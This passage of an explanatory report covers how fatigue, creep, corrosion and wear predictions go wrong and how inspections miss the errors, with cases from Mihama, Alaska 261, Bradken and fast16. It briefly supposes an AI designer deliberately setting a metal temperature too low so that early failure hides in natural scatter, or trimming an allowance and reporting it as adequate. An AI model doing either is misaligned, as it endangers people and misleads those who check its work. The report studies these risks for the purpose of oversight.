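Recovery has begun but is incomplete. The Air Current (2026) reported in the spring that hundreds of aircraft were still waiting for inspections. In July, AIN's *Pratt & Whitney Nears the End of the GTF Engine Saga* (2026) put the actual peak at around 650 A320neos. It quoted Rick Deurloo, who runs Pratt's commercial engine business, as hoping to put the problem behind the company "in 2027 or 2028". Airbus's commercial aircraft chief also expects the company's engine troubles to end by 2028, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Futuristic design or stability?* FlightGlobal's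 *Pratt & Whitney targets end of decade for full GTF recovery* gives a later date for full recovery. The dates may differ partly because the engine also had other durability problems, which some people may not be counting.

FlightGlobal attributes the suspect discs to a manufacturing problem, so this was an honest error. AIN places the contamination at a supplier, while AirInsight places it in one of Pratt's own facilities. A reviewer could have confirmed every stress and load cycle in the disc calculation without learning anything about the powder. The first suspect parts were more than seven years old when the problem became public. Because so many discs were made with powder from the same source, one false assumption, that the metal was clean, affected much of a fleet, which makes this another common-cause error.

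### Creep tests and the Larson-Miller parameter

In a creep rupture test, which is simple but slow, a technician hangs a load on a metal specimen in a furnace, keeps the temperature steady and records how long the specimen takes to break. Tests at several stresses and temperatures show how creep life depends on both. Engineers often summarise the result as a rupture strength, the stress that would break the metal after a stated time at a stated temperature. For power stations the usual time is 100,000 hours, or about 11.4 years.

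Higher temperatures speed up the movement of atoms that lets metal creep, so a short test in a hotter furnace can stand in for a long one at the working temperature. Two American engineers, F. R. Larson and James Miller, published the most widely used conversion in 1952. If creep is a single process that speeds up with heat in the way that chemical reactions do, the logarithm of the rupture time rises in a straight line as 1/T increases, which means that cooler metal lasts longer. Rearranging that line gives

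P = T × (C + log t)

where T is the temperature in kelvin, t is the rupture time in hours, log is the logarithm to base 10, and C is a constant, often about 20. P is the Larson-Miller parameter. At a given stress it should have the same value at every temperature.

A part with a predicted creep life of 100,000 hours at 823 K (550 °C) has log t = 5, so P = 823 × (20 + 5) = 20,575. If the metal actually runs at 833 K under the same stress, P stays the same and C + log t = 20,575 / 833 = 24.70. Log t is then 4.70, so the extra 10 degrees halves the part's life to about 50,000 hours.

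Cesar Moreno, an engineer at a boiler-service company, reports a similar figure in *HRSG DESIGN*. His company's calculations for particular boilers showed that an extra 11 °F, or about 6 °C, cut operating hours by up to 40%. Engineers can add up creep damage much as they do fatigue damage, by dividing the hours at each temperature by the life at that temperature and summing the results. A part that spends a tenth of its time at 833 K and the rest at 823 K would last about 91,000 hours.

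### Why the ratings go beyond the tests

Steelmakers cannot test a steel for 30 years before selling it for a 30-year boiler, so engineers extrapolate early creep ratings from shorter tests with a formula such as Larson-Miller. Kimura (2024), in *Development of 500,000-hour material strength standards of 9Cr-1Mo-V steel*, puts the limit of reliable extrapolation at about three times the length of the tests. By that rule, a 100,000-hour rating needs tests of nearly four years. Kimura also discusses new high-temperature reactors with a design life of 60 years. The code writers wanted ratings up to 500,000 hours for these reactors, which would need tests of about 19 years.

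Some laboratories run tests this long. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) began its creep programme in 1966, and Sawada's *Material Degradation of Heat-Resistant Steels during Long-Term Creep Exposure* (2026) shows a carbon steel specimen that broke after 232,983.5 hours, more than 26 years. But most of the specimens behind a rating break much sooner. ASME Standards Technology's *Verification of Allowable Stresses In ASME Section III Subsection NH* drew on nearly 1,700 rupture tests of a single steel to review ratings up to 600,000 hours. Such a large number of tests can give a false sense of security, because short tests cannot show a change in the metal that takes ten years to appear, however many are run.

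The choice of C also matters far more in a long extrapolation than in the small temperature change above. Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, fitted the formula to NIMS tests of one steel. They got values of C close to 27 using all the tests, and about 20.5 using only the tests at low stress, which are nearer to service conditions. Both values come from respectable fits to real data. If a specimen breaks after 10,000 hours at 650 °C, the predicted life at 600 °C under the same stress is about 250,000 hours with C = 20.5 and about 560,000 hours with C = 26.5.

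Measurements on pipes from working plants support the lower value for this steel. *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* (Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura, 2025) reports a C of 18 to 21 for the steel itself and 16 to 21 for welded joints, based on tests of metal that had already spent more than 100,000 hours in service. It also notes that researchers still disagree about whether the effect of temperature stays the same over a whole service life. If the effect changes, no single C is right for the whole of that life.

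### The falling strength of Grade 91

The steel in these studies is Grade 91, which contains about 9% chromium and 1% molybdenum, with small additions of vanadium and niobium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States developed it in the 1970s, and power stations now use it widely for hot steam pipes and boiler tubes. It is strong when hot, and Moreno says that walls made from it can be up to about 40% thinner than walls made from traditional boiler steels for the same creep life. The safety of these thinner walls therefore depends heavily on the steel's long-term rating.

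In 1995 the European Creep Collaborative Committee, a group that pools test results, rated the steel's rupture strength at 94 megapascals for 100,000 hours at 600 °C. Cipolla and Gabrel report in *New Creep Rupture Assessment of Grade 91* that the committee had results from about 1,500 broken specimens, but only 11 had lasted more than 50,000 hours and none had reached 100,000. The database appeared to satisfy the rule of three, since 34 specimens had lasted more than 30,000 hours.

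By 2005 the committee had 32 broken specimens that had lasted more than 50,000 hours, including three beyond 100,000. Cipolla and Gabrel's two preferred methods put the strength at 86 and 84 megapascals, about 10% below the 1995 figure. When they fitted the Larson-Miller formula to the same data, they got 94 megapascals, the same as in 1995. They called this a dangerous overestimate, because the curve did not bend enough to follow the drop in strength at long times. A checker who recalculated the rating with Larson-Miller, the most familiar formula, would have confirmed the old value.

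The 2025 NIMS study gives an even lower figure, 78 megapascals. Its data came from 11 heats (separate batches of molten steel), so the metal tested may explain part of the difference from the European figure. The fitting method also matters, since Kimura and colleagues got 83 to 87 megapascals when they fitted all their tests together, but 78 when they split the tests at half the yield stress and fitted the high-stress and low-stress groups separately.

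The split has a physical cause. Grade 91 gets much of its strength from a fine internal structure and from tiny particles that obstruct deformation. Sawada explains that this structure softens fairly evenly under high stress, but softens first along the old grain boundaries under low stress. Over long periods, a new compound also forms and consumes the strengthening particles. A short test at high stress breaks the specimen before these slower changes have much effect, so adding more short tests did not correct the rating.

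The drop from 94 to 85 megapascals is only about 10%, but it shortens the predicted life by much more. On Cipolla and Gabrel's new figures, a part under a steady 94 megapascals at 600 °C would last about 50,000 hours, half of what the 1995 rating implied. Kimura and colleagues' fitted equation gives about 41,000 hours.

Design codes keep the working stress well below the rupture strength, which absorbs some of the error. ASME, the American society that publishes the boiler code, takes the lowest of three stresses, as Kimura explains:

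- the average stress that makes the metal creep by 0.01% in 1,000 hours
- 67% of the average stress that breaks it in 100,000 hours
- 80% of the minimum stress that breaks it in 100,000 hours

The 67% rule gives 63 megapascals when applied to the 1995 European figure and 52 when applied to the NIMS figure. At 600 °C and 63 megapascals, the NIMS equation still gives an average life of about 270,000 hours. So the overestimate alone should not have caused sound pipe of average strength to break within 100,000 hours.

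Some pipes failed much sooner. Yaguchi and colleagues describe steam leaks at welded joints after about 65,000 hours in Grade 91 and about 33,000 hours in Grade 122, a related steel. Welding heats a narrow band of steel next to the joint and lowers the creep strength of part of it, so a rating for plain pipe can be much too high for a welded one. Yaguchi and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to the gap between the assumed and actual long-term strength. Poor fabrication can contribute to the same failure. *Guidelines and Specifications for High Reliability Fossil Power Plants* (2021), from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, puts more weight on fabrication and warns that mistakes in processing can leave Grade 91 parts far below their expected strength when hot.

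Japan was the first to act. After a steam leak at a power station in June 2004, investigators concluded that the steel's creep strength was lower than the value used to set its allowable stress, which the authorities then reduced. *Re-Evaluation of Long-Term Creep Strength of Base Metal* reports that Japanese experts reviewed the ratings in 2004–2005, 2010 and 2015, and Yaguchi and colleagues say that every review has lowered them. In *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Base Metal*, Kimura and Yaguchi describe the most recent review, which reduced the 2015 values for Grade 91 pipe again.

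Kimura told ASME's code committee about the Japanese findings in August 2005. ASME's 2021 code cut the allowable stress for Grade 91 at 1,100 °F (593 °C) by 15.5% for the ordinary composition and 11.6% for a stricter one, according to Moreno. Since wall thickness is inversely proportional to allowable stress, a new pipe of the ordinary composition needs a wall about 18% thicker. Pipes already in service kept the walls they were built with under the older ratings. The 2021 cut came 33 years after the steel was first used in a large ultra-supercritical power station, in 1988.

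### Which inputs matter most

Each prediction has one or two inputs that can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The figures below come from the examples above.

| Prediction | Dominant input | Effect of an error | How well engineers know it before service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue life from the stress-life curve | Stress range at the worst point | 10% more stress leaves 62–75% of the life | Fairly well if the loads are right, but the loads are a forecast of how people will use the part |
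| Fatigue life from crack growth | Length of the starting crack | 2 mm instead of 1 mm removes 37% of the life | Only as well as they know what inspectors can miss |
| Creep life at a known strength | Temperature of the metal | 10 °C more halves the life | They can measure steam temperature closely, but often have to calculate that of the metal |
| Creep life of a newer steel | Long-term rupture strength | A 10% overestimate roughly halves the life | Poorly until some tests have lasted nearly as long as the part must |

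A checker can compare some of these inputs with public data. Codes and data sheets give stress-life curves for common metals and creep ratings for common steels, so a value that differs from them should stand out, although the published value can also be wrong, as it was for Grade 91. Load histories and metal temperatures are specific to the machine, so checking them requires records from similar equipment or a separate calculation of how the plant will run. The designer may be the only party who has done such a calculation.

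Natural variation in creep life makes small design errors hard to recognise after a part fails. Kimura and colleagues found that creep lives differed about tenfold between heats of Grade 91 that all met the same specification. If an AI designer deliberately assumed a metal temperature 10 °C too low, the part would fail at half its predicted life, which would still be within that range.

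## How are inspection intervals chosen, and when do they miss the damage?

Inspection should catch errors in a design calculation, because a measured wall thickness or a detected crack is evidence about the real metal, whatever the designer assumed. But the date of a new component's first inspection usually depends on a predicted life, often the same one the designer used. If the assumed corrosion rate is too low, it becomes a common-cause error that makes the wall too thin and the first inspection too late.

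### Half the remaining life

For pressure vessels in refineries and chemical plants, a widely used rule comes from API 510, the American Petroleum Institute's inspection code. Its 2006 edition, *Pressure Vessel Inspection Code*, limits the time between inspections to half the vessel's remaining life or ten years, whichever is less. The remaining life is

(measured thickness − required thickness) / corrosion rate

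where the required thickness excludes any corrosion allowance. If less than four years remain, the interval can be the whole remaining life, up to two years. A later wording in SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies* has the same limits and applies them to thickness measurements too. SAFTENG does not name the edition it quotes. The latest is the 11th, which the trade journal Inspectioneering dates to October 2022.

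At the assumed corrosion rate of 0.1 mm a year, the example vessel with a 13 mm wall and a 3 mm allowance has a predicted life of 30 years when new. Half of that is 15 years, so the ten-year limit applies and the first inspection may fall in year 10. If the true rate is 0.3 mm a year, the allowance will run out that same year.

An inspection in year 5 would find 11.5 mm of wall instead of the expected 12.5 mm. The owner could then calculate the true rate and a remaining life of five years. That would bring the next inspection forward to year 7.5 and leave time to plan a repair. API 510 requires this correction once someone finds that the assumed rate was wrong.

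Setting the inspection interval at half the remaining life protects against a corrosion rate up to twice the assumed one. The ten-year limit adds some protection for vessels with long predicted lives, so the 30-year vessel can just tolerate three times the assumed rate. The earlier vessel, with a 12 mm wall and a 20-year life, cannot, because its first inspection may also fall in year 10. At 0.3 mm a year, its wall would by then be only 9 mm thick, 1 mm below the minimum. Errors this large in the assumed rate are common.

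API 510 has a second precaution for vessels in corrosive service. When engineers calculate the highest pressure allowed in such a vessel, they subtract from the wall thickness twice the metal loss they expect before the next inspection. But they calculate this loss from the same corrosion rate, so a rate that is three times too low defeats this precaution as well.

A new vessel has no history of thickness readings. Under the 2006 edition, its owner can take a corrosion rate from similar vessels, from experience or from published data. The code requires a measurement after about 1,000 hours (six weeks) of service only if none of these gives a rate. A confident but false estimate therefore removes an early measurement that the code would have required if no rate had been available. A checker can ask for this measurement anyway. It also helps to know whether the owner's rate came from readings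 on its other vessels, which are independent of the designer, or was copied from the design documents.

The assumed rate can also affect the kind of inspection. API 510 lets inspectors examine some vessels from the outside while they are running, instead of going inside. Among other conditions, the vessel must have more than ten years of life left and a general corrosion rate known to be below 0.125 mm a year. The example vessel would meet both conditions at its assumed rate but not at its true one. The code also requires at least five years of experience with the same or similar contents, which makes it harder to rely on an estimate alone.

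### The window for finding a crack

Inspectors can measure the thickness left by corrosion at any stage, but they can easily miss a small crack. To test how well inspectors find cracks, engineers give them a mix of uncracked specimens and specimens with cracks of known lengths, then record how many cracks they detect. Plotting the share found at each length gives a probability-of-detection curve, which rises from near zero for tiny cracks towards one for large ones.

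Aircraft engineers often summarise the curve by the crack length that inspectors find at least 90% of the time, with 95% statistical confidence. Finding 29 out of 29 cracks of one length is just enough to support such a claim, because inspectors who could find only 90% of cracks that long would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

A detection curve applies only to a particular method, part and set of working conditions. Someone at a clean bench will find smaller cracks than someone reaching past a bracket to examine a painted weld. A checker therefore needs to know whether the trials behind the curve resembled the real inspection. The engineer also should not rely on the smallest crack inspectors have ever found, because they may miss much longer ones.

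Inspectors have to find a crack between the time it becomes reliably detectable and the time it reaches its critical length and breaks the part. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2003), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, quotes FAA guidance on this window. For airliner structures, engineers generally allow at least two inspections in the time a visually detectable crack takes to cause a failure, so the interval should be no more than half that time.

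The earlier Paris-law formula, 1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁, also gives the size of this window. Suppose the critical length is 25 mm and the engineer assumes inspectors can reliably find a 1 mm crack. The window is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 units, where one unit is about 1.6 million cycles for the steel and stress in the earlier example. The engineer sets the interval at half of that, 0.4 units.

If inspectors can in fact reliably find only cracks of 4 mm or more, the window is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 units. That is shorter than the inspection interval, so a crack that reaches 4 mm just after one inspection will break the part before the next.

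If cracks start at random times, a quarter of them will pass through the whole window without an inspection. If each inspection finds only 90% of the cracks within its range, the original plan should miss about 1% of cracks, but the actual schedule would miss about a third. The 1% is optimistic because it treats the two inspections as independent, and both may miss a crack in an awkward corner for the same reason. To fit two inspections into the true window, the engineer would have to cut the interval from about 650,000 cycles to 240,000.

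If the true stress range is 10% higher than the engineer assumed, the window also shrinks, from 0.8 units to 0.6. An inspection interval of half the original window would still give inspectors at least one chance to find every crack if this were the only error, but it does not cover a fourfold error in the detectable length.

### How low predicted risk reduces the evidence

In risk-based inspection, an owner estimates how likely each piece of equipment is to fail and how serious the failure would be, then inspects the riskiest equipment most often. Compared with fixed intervals, this makes better use of inspectors' time. A large plant can have thousands of vessels and pipes, and a corroding vessel full of toxic gas needs more attention than a clean water tank. Opening a vessel also carries risks, and API 510 tells owners to consider the dangers of shutdown and start-up and the corrosion that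 air and moisture can cause inside an open vessel.

For these reasons, the code allows a risk assessment to justify an interval longer than half the remaining life, or longer than ten years. If the interval is longer than ten years, an engineer and an inspector must review the assessment at least every ten years. Where failure is unlikely or would do little harm, owners can also measure in fewer places or stop measuring altogether, though they should consult a corrosion specialist before making large cuts.

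The estimated likelihood of failure depends heavily on the predicted rate of damage. An article summary in Inspectioneering's *Pressure Vessels* describes thickness readings and corrosion rates as critical to both risk-based and half-life intervals. If the predicted rate is too high, inspectors come early, find less damage than they expected and can correct the rate. A rate that is too low can go uncorrected for much longer, because inspectors come late and measure fewer places. If a risk assessment based on the false rate postponed the example vessel's first inspection to year 15, the wall would be down to 8.5 mm before anyone measured it.

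One defence is to measure some low-risk places too. Japanese operators of pressurised water reactors had guidelines that called for this in steel pipes. According to *Secondary Piping Rupture Accident at Mihama Power Station, Unit 3* (2005), the final report by Japan's nuclear safety regulator, NISA, operators had to inspect every place with disturbed flow in the systems most prone to thinning. In other systems, they sampled about 25% of such places every ten years. The sampled places generally thinned more slowly, but NISA found a few that were losing metal as fast as those in the most prone systems.

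### Mihama, 2004: a place missing from the list

On 9 August 2004, a pipe 56 cm across burst in the turbine building of Mihama Unit 3, a Kansai Electric reactor. The pipe carried non-radioactive water at about 140 °C. Escaping steam and hot water killed five workers and injured six. The 105 workers in the building were preparing for an inspection due to start five days later.

The pipe entered service in 1976 with a wall about 10 mm thick. Technical standards required at least 4.7 mm, but investigators measured 0.4 mm at the thinnest point. The burst was just downstream of an orifice, a plate with a hole in it used to measure flow. Turbulence behind the plate had helped the water wear and corrode the steel. The wall at the same place in a parallel pipe had thinned to 1.8 mm.

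Kansai Electric's guidelines predicted the rate of thinning very well. They gave 0.45 mm per 10,000 hours of operation for this kind of pipe, and NISA calculated that the burst section had thinned at 0.47 mm. Dividing the loss from the nominal thickness by the operating time gives a slightly higher rate, about 0.52 mm. At the guideline rate, the wall would have reached its 4.7 mm minimum after about 118,000 hours, but the pipe ran for 185,700. The guidelines called for an inspection before the remaining life fell below two years. That inspection would have been due in the early 1990s if the plant ran at a fairly steady pace.

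Nobody measured the pipe then because it was not on the inspection list. Kansai Electric had written the inspection guidelines in 1990 in response to a pipe rupture at the Surry power station in the United States. It added the stretch of pipe downstream of flow-measuring orifices, which Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had not included in its earlier inspections. Kansai Electric then hired Mitsubishi to apply the new guidelines. Mitsubishi left the planning to one experienced employee, and the check on that person's work was largely a formality. The lists for Kansai Electric's 11 reactors omitted 42 places, three of them at Mihama 3. Mitsubishi had corrected ten of the omissions by 1995 but did not tell Kansai Electric.

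Nihon Arm, a Kansai Electric subsidiary, took over the work in 1996. In 2003, while correcting differences between its database and the pipe drawings, it found that the place was missing from the inspection list. It added the place and proposed measuring it at the next scheduled inspection, its normal procedure for any place without a reading. A quick calculation in 2003 using the guideline rate would have predicted a wall only about 2 mm thick. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Final Reports on Mihama-3 Accident*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, criticizes the official reports for not settling whether anyone had assessed the remaining life. It also notes that operators had corrected the same omission at four other reactors.

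One of those was Tsuruga 2. Hosokawa, writing for the same group in *a running report on the Mihama-3 accident*, says that the operator and Mitsubishi found the omission there in December 2000 by comparing the inspection handbook with a map of the actual pipes. At its own plants, Kansai Electric mainly checked the finished list, and NISA found that the company had not adequately checked the drawings behind it. A checker at Mihama would have needed a separate record of what was in the plant, and an independent check of the thinning rate would not have helped.

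Kansai Electric was also confident in its data. The Japan Times' *Kepco pipe safety report approved by state in 00* (2004) quotes a 2000 company report, which the government had certified as appropriate. The company wrote that after several years of measurements it understood how the pipes corroded, so "we have set a more economical inspection standard". Its confidence was reasonable for the places it had measured, since NISA later found that the guideline rates held for most pipes, but it had no measurements from the places missing from the list.

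Even when inspectors found thin pipe, Kansai Electric did not always replace it promptly. NISA counted 78 cases in which the company postponed proper repairs although the pipe had less than a year of calculated life left. In 46 of them, the wall was already at or below the required thickness. The company usually justified the delay with a new calculation that used the actual operating pressure, much as Chevron had justified a lower thickness limit at Richmond.

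### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

At Mihama, an inspection came too late because of a clerical omission. In the case of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, the airline and the regulator had approved each step that delayed the aircraft's inspection. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people on board.

A long screw turning inside a nut adjusted the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps control pitch. The nut's threads had worn so thin that they sheared off. The NTSB attributed the wear to insufficient lubrication by the airline. Mechanics normally monitored wear by measuring the end play, which is how far the screw can move within the nut. The limit was 0.040 inches (about 1 mm).

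The original design had no regular check. Its engineers expected the assembly to last 30,000 flight hours, with end play reaching 0.0265 inches by then. In 1966 operators reported faster wear than expected, and the next year the manufacturer introduced the end-play check and the 0.040-inch limit. The predicted wear rate depended on frequent greasing, and an early design document specified new grease every 300 to 350 hours. The manufacturer's first maintenance plans allowed 600 to 900 hours. Alaska Airlines started with a greasing interval below that range, but NTSB's figures show that it later extended both the greasing and end-play check intervals.

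| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between end-play checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | not given | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Some of the increase came from a change of units. The airline began to schedule this work in calendar months with no limit on flight hours, so the intervals grew in flight hours as its aircraft flew more. In 1996 it extended the interval between end-play checks from 26 months to 30, an increase of 15%. The increase was about 50% in flight hours, the measure that matters for wear.

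The two extensions made each other more dangerous. Greasing the nut less often made fast wear more likely if a mechanic missed a lubrication or did it badly, and checking it less often gave mechanics fewer chances to notice. The aircraft's last check, in September 1997, measured end play of 0.040 and 0.033 inches, so the nut was still within the limit. The aircraft then flew nearly 9,000 hours, in which the end play should have grown by only about 0.009 inches at the expected wear rate. The NTSB calculated that the threads would begin to give way at about 0.093 inches of wear, so the actual rate was probably at least six times the expected one.

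The next check was not due until March 2000. The manufacturer recommended a check at least every 7,200 hours, and on that schedule one would have taken place 1,800 to 2,000 hours before the crash. The NTSB concluded that that check could have found the excessive wear, although it also considered the manufacturer's interval too long.

A long interval did not always lead to severe wear. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that nationwide inspections after the crash found problems in six of Alaska's 34 aircraft of this type but in none of US Airways' 62, which had the same 2,500-hour lubrication interval. This is compatible with the NTSB's explanation. A long interval may cause no trouble if mechanics do every lubrication well, but it leaves less margin if they do one badly.

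The evidence behind the extensions was weak. To justify the 1996 change to its end-play checks, Alaska Airlines gave the FAA maintenance histories from five aircraft. These covered a whole package of tasks, and nobody analysed the end-play check separately. Both the airline and the FAA apparently treated the lack of significant past problems with the part as enough reason to check it less often. The NTSB rejected that reasoning for critical parts. The manufacturer had also extended its recommended lubrication interval to 3,600 hours without consulting its design engineers or considering its earlier recommendation.

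After the crash, the FAA cut the end-play interval to 2,000 hours and required lubrication every 650 hours. The NTSB argued that even this might be too long. Grit had caused one nut on a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft to wear 15 times faster than expected, at 0.015 inches per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a nut just inside the limit would reach about 0.069 inches of wear by the next check and, if mechanics missed that check, about 0.099 inches by the one after. The FAA replied that the nut could safely carry normal loads with more than 0.080 inches of wear, and that mechanics might notice metal debris when they greased it. The NTSB still wanted at least two chances to catch dangerous wear, even if a nut wore faster than expected. It also asked the FAA to require airlines to calculate each aircraft's wear rate from its own measurements and investigate unusually high rates.

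## Has anyone tampered with designs or test records so that failure came later?

People have deliberately falsified test records, corrupted engineering calculations, altered a design file and run machines in ways that wore them out early. None of the well-documented cases involved a corrosion, wear, fatigue or creep allowance that someone set too low, and none involved AI. They are still the closest precedents available and give some idea of how long tampering can last and how it comes to light. Investigators never discovered the tampering in these cases by tracing it back from a broken part.

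### Bradken's steel

Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the US Navy's leading supplier of cast high-yield steel, which withstands high stress before it deforms permanently. Shipbuilders used the castings in submarine hulls. The Navy set standards for the steel's strength and toughness (resistance to breaking once cracked) so that a hull would survive events such as a collision.

Many of the castings failed these tests in the foundry's laboratory, and Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, falsified the results. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), she did this over 32 years for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry cast for the Navy. Thomas pleaded guilty in November 2021, and a judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison in February 2022.

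A laboratory employee discovered the fraud in May 2017 after finding altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Metallurgist Gets 2.5 Years for Faking Tests on Sub Parts* describes the employee as a metallurgist being groomed to replace Thomas. Court filings contain no evidence that Bradken's managers knew before then. In the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. Pays $10.8 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that the company's internal controls were too weak to identify hundreds of false results. Bradken may therefore have uncovered the fraud because it was preparing a successor to Thomas, rather than through its controls.

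Retesting the steel could have revealed the problem at any time in those 32 years. If half the castings were substandard and the Navy had retested five at random, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one of them was bad. The chance of catching the fraud would have been somewhat lower, because a casting that had narrowly failed might pass a second time. But fraud this frequent could hardly have lasted three decades if anyone outside the laboratory had regularly repeated its tests. Retesting the steel would not expose a low corrosion allowance, because the steel itself can be good.

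Bradken first reported the discrepancies to the Navy, but then made misleading statements suggesting that fraud was not the cause. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) describes the company's later agreement with prosecutors, in which it admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation and the Navy's efforts to reduce the risk. Bradken also agreed to install a laboratory information system with anti-fraud controls and to publish a detailed account of its mistakes in a trade journal.

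Nobody alleged that any hull had failed, but the Navy had to work out whether 30 submarines were safe. By February 2022 it had spent nearly $14 million on this, including 50,000 hours of engineering work. This averages about 1,700 hours per submarine, or most of a working year for one engineer. The Navy also has to monitor some of the substandard parts, which adds to its maintenance costs.

Other buyers may have had the same problem. In April 2022, nearly five years after the discovery, the Department of Energy told its sites and the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons to locate, evaluate and report any components they might have bought from Bradken (*Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications*, 2022).

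The long delay may have reduced what the government could recover. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Bradken covers parts delivered between August 2009 and May 2017, and mentions at least 50 heats with falsified results. Bradken paid $10.9 million, less than the Navy had spent by 2022, and only half of it was restitution. The agreement probably leaves out earlier years partly because US law generally bars such claims more than ten years after the violation. The owner of a vessel with a bad 20-year allowance could run into a similar time limit before the vessel failed.

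Low toughness mainly weakens a part against sudden overload, but it also shortens the time the part can safely carry a growing crack. In the earlier Paris-law example, a part made of steel 30% less tough (a made-up figure) would break when the crack reached about 12 mm instead of 25 mm. The total growth time would fall by only 11%, but if inspectors can reliably find only cracks of 4 mm or more, the time they have to catch one would fall by 29%. An owner might therefore inspect substandard parts more often even if none has cracked.

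Thomas committed fraud, but there is no sign that she wanted a hull to fail. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and said she thought she knew better than those who set the standards. Her case resembles an AI designer trimming an allowance to save weight and then reporting it as adequate. It is good evidence that one trusted person's false reports can go undetected for decades, but much weaker evidence of how a saboteur would behave.

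### fast16

Thomas falsified the results of tests on real metal, whereas the malware fast16 corrupted calculations that engineers run before they build anything. The security company SentinelOne made it public in April 2026, about 21 years after its oldest known components were written. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), it introduced small but systematic errors into the results of high-precision simulations. The researchers thought such errors could slow down scientific research, degrade engineered systems over time or even contribute to catastrophic damage.

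SentinelOne had not yet identified all the affected programs and did not know what the errors were meant to achieve. Its best candidates for the affected programs were three that engineers used for crash testing, structural analysis and environmental modelling. If the errors were meant to degrade a system over time, that would come close to sabotaging its allowances.

SentinelOne pointed out that checking the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the operation. However, fast16 could spread to other computers on the same network, so a second calculation was less likely to differ from the first. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, one of the people who uncovered it, told the US public radio network NPR that an engineer who distrusted a result could try another computer and get exactly the same wrong answer (Fountain, 2026, *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's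 nuclear*).

This is a common-cause error that someone created on purpose. It could be worse than having no second check, because an engineer who sees two computers agree will reasonably stop suspecting the computers and start suspecting the design. Mitsubishi's comparison of San Onofre with its other steam generators had the same weakness, without any tampering. A check independent of fast16 would have required a computer never exposed to the site's network, or a physical experiment.

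*Fast16*, a later analysis by another security company, Symantec, confirmed that fast16 tampered with two simulation programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. The tampering affected only simulations of high explosives that matched nuclear weapons research, so an engineer who tested a tampered program on a car crash, one of its ordinary uses, would have seen nothing wrong. A checker therefore needs to test a program on something close to the real design, since passing a standard test problem does not clear it. The faulty program at San Onofre also needed this kind of test.

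Symantec's finding also makes fast16 a less direct precedent for tampering with service-life calculations. Nothing in its analysis suggests that the software altered a corrosion rate, fatigue life or creep life. The damage would have come from wrong decisions during research, probably long before there was a finished product that could age.

The people running the simulations may have noticed that something was wrong. fast16 was tailored to as many as ten versions of the two programs, and the attackers seem to have added one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that users noticed an anomaly and went back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. This assumes that the attackers added versions in the order they needed them. A second group of users who had never upgraded could also explain the order. Symantec calls the evidence anecdotal and says it remains unclear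 how users reacted, although it thinks an expert might have spotted inconsistencies between the altered figures and others that depended on them.

How easily users would notice an error also depends on its direction. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, writes that the false data was meant to make engineers believe their tests were failing. Symantec leaves open whether failures looked like successes or successes like failures. If Zetter is right, fast16's users saw bad results, and people usually look for the cause of bad results. A degradation allowance that is too low produces a lighter, cheaper design that passes review, and reviewers have less reason to question it. The possible signs of suspicion among fast16's users are therefore only weak grounds for expecting someone to notice a low allowance.

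Even if the users soon noticed their odd results, no one explained them publicly for two decades. The name "fast16" appeared in 2017 in a leak of tools that seem to have come from the US National Security Agency. Someone had uploaded a copy of its main program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software, nearly ten years before SentinelOne's report, but almost none of the antivirus products there flagged it. SentinelOne's researchers found the copy while looking for early examples of a particular programming technique, and a clue inside it led them to the leaked name.

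Nobody has publicly established who made fast16, whom it was aimed at or whether it changed the course of any weapons programme. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, calls Iran a credible target in an analysis that Homeland Security Newswire republished as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. Fountain notes that North Korea also had a nuclear programme at the time. The CIA and the National Security Agency declined to comment to him, and the Israeli military did not respond.

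This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about blaming an AI designer for a bad figure. An honest AI using a corrupted simulation program would pass on the false result, just as an honest engineer would. Investigators would need to examine the program and the computer it ran on as well as the AI.

### Stuxnet's early version

Stuxnet, which is much better known than fast16, attacked the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Zetter, who wrote a book about it, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the United States and Israel were behind it. An early version, in circulation by 2007, put extra stress on the centrifuges. The German security analyst Ralph Langner later argued that Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once, but wanted to shorten the machines' lives and make the breakdowns look like ordinary unreliability.

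Of these cases, Stuxnet's early version comes closest to sabotaging a wear allowance, because the damage was meant to build up in service. But it changed how the machines ran, not their design, so independent measurements of the operating conditions could have exposed the interference while it was happening. If a designer had assumed too low a rate of wear, the operating conditions could match the specification, and only measurements of the wear itself would reveal the error.

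### A propeller that lasted 103 seconds

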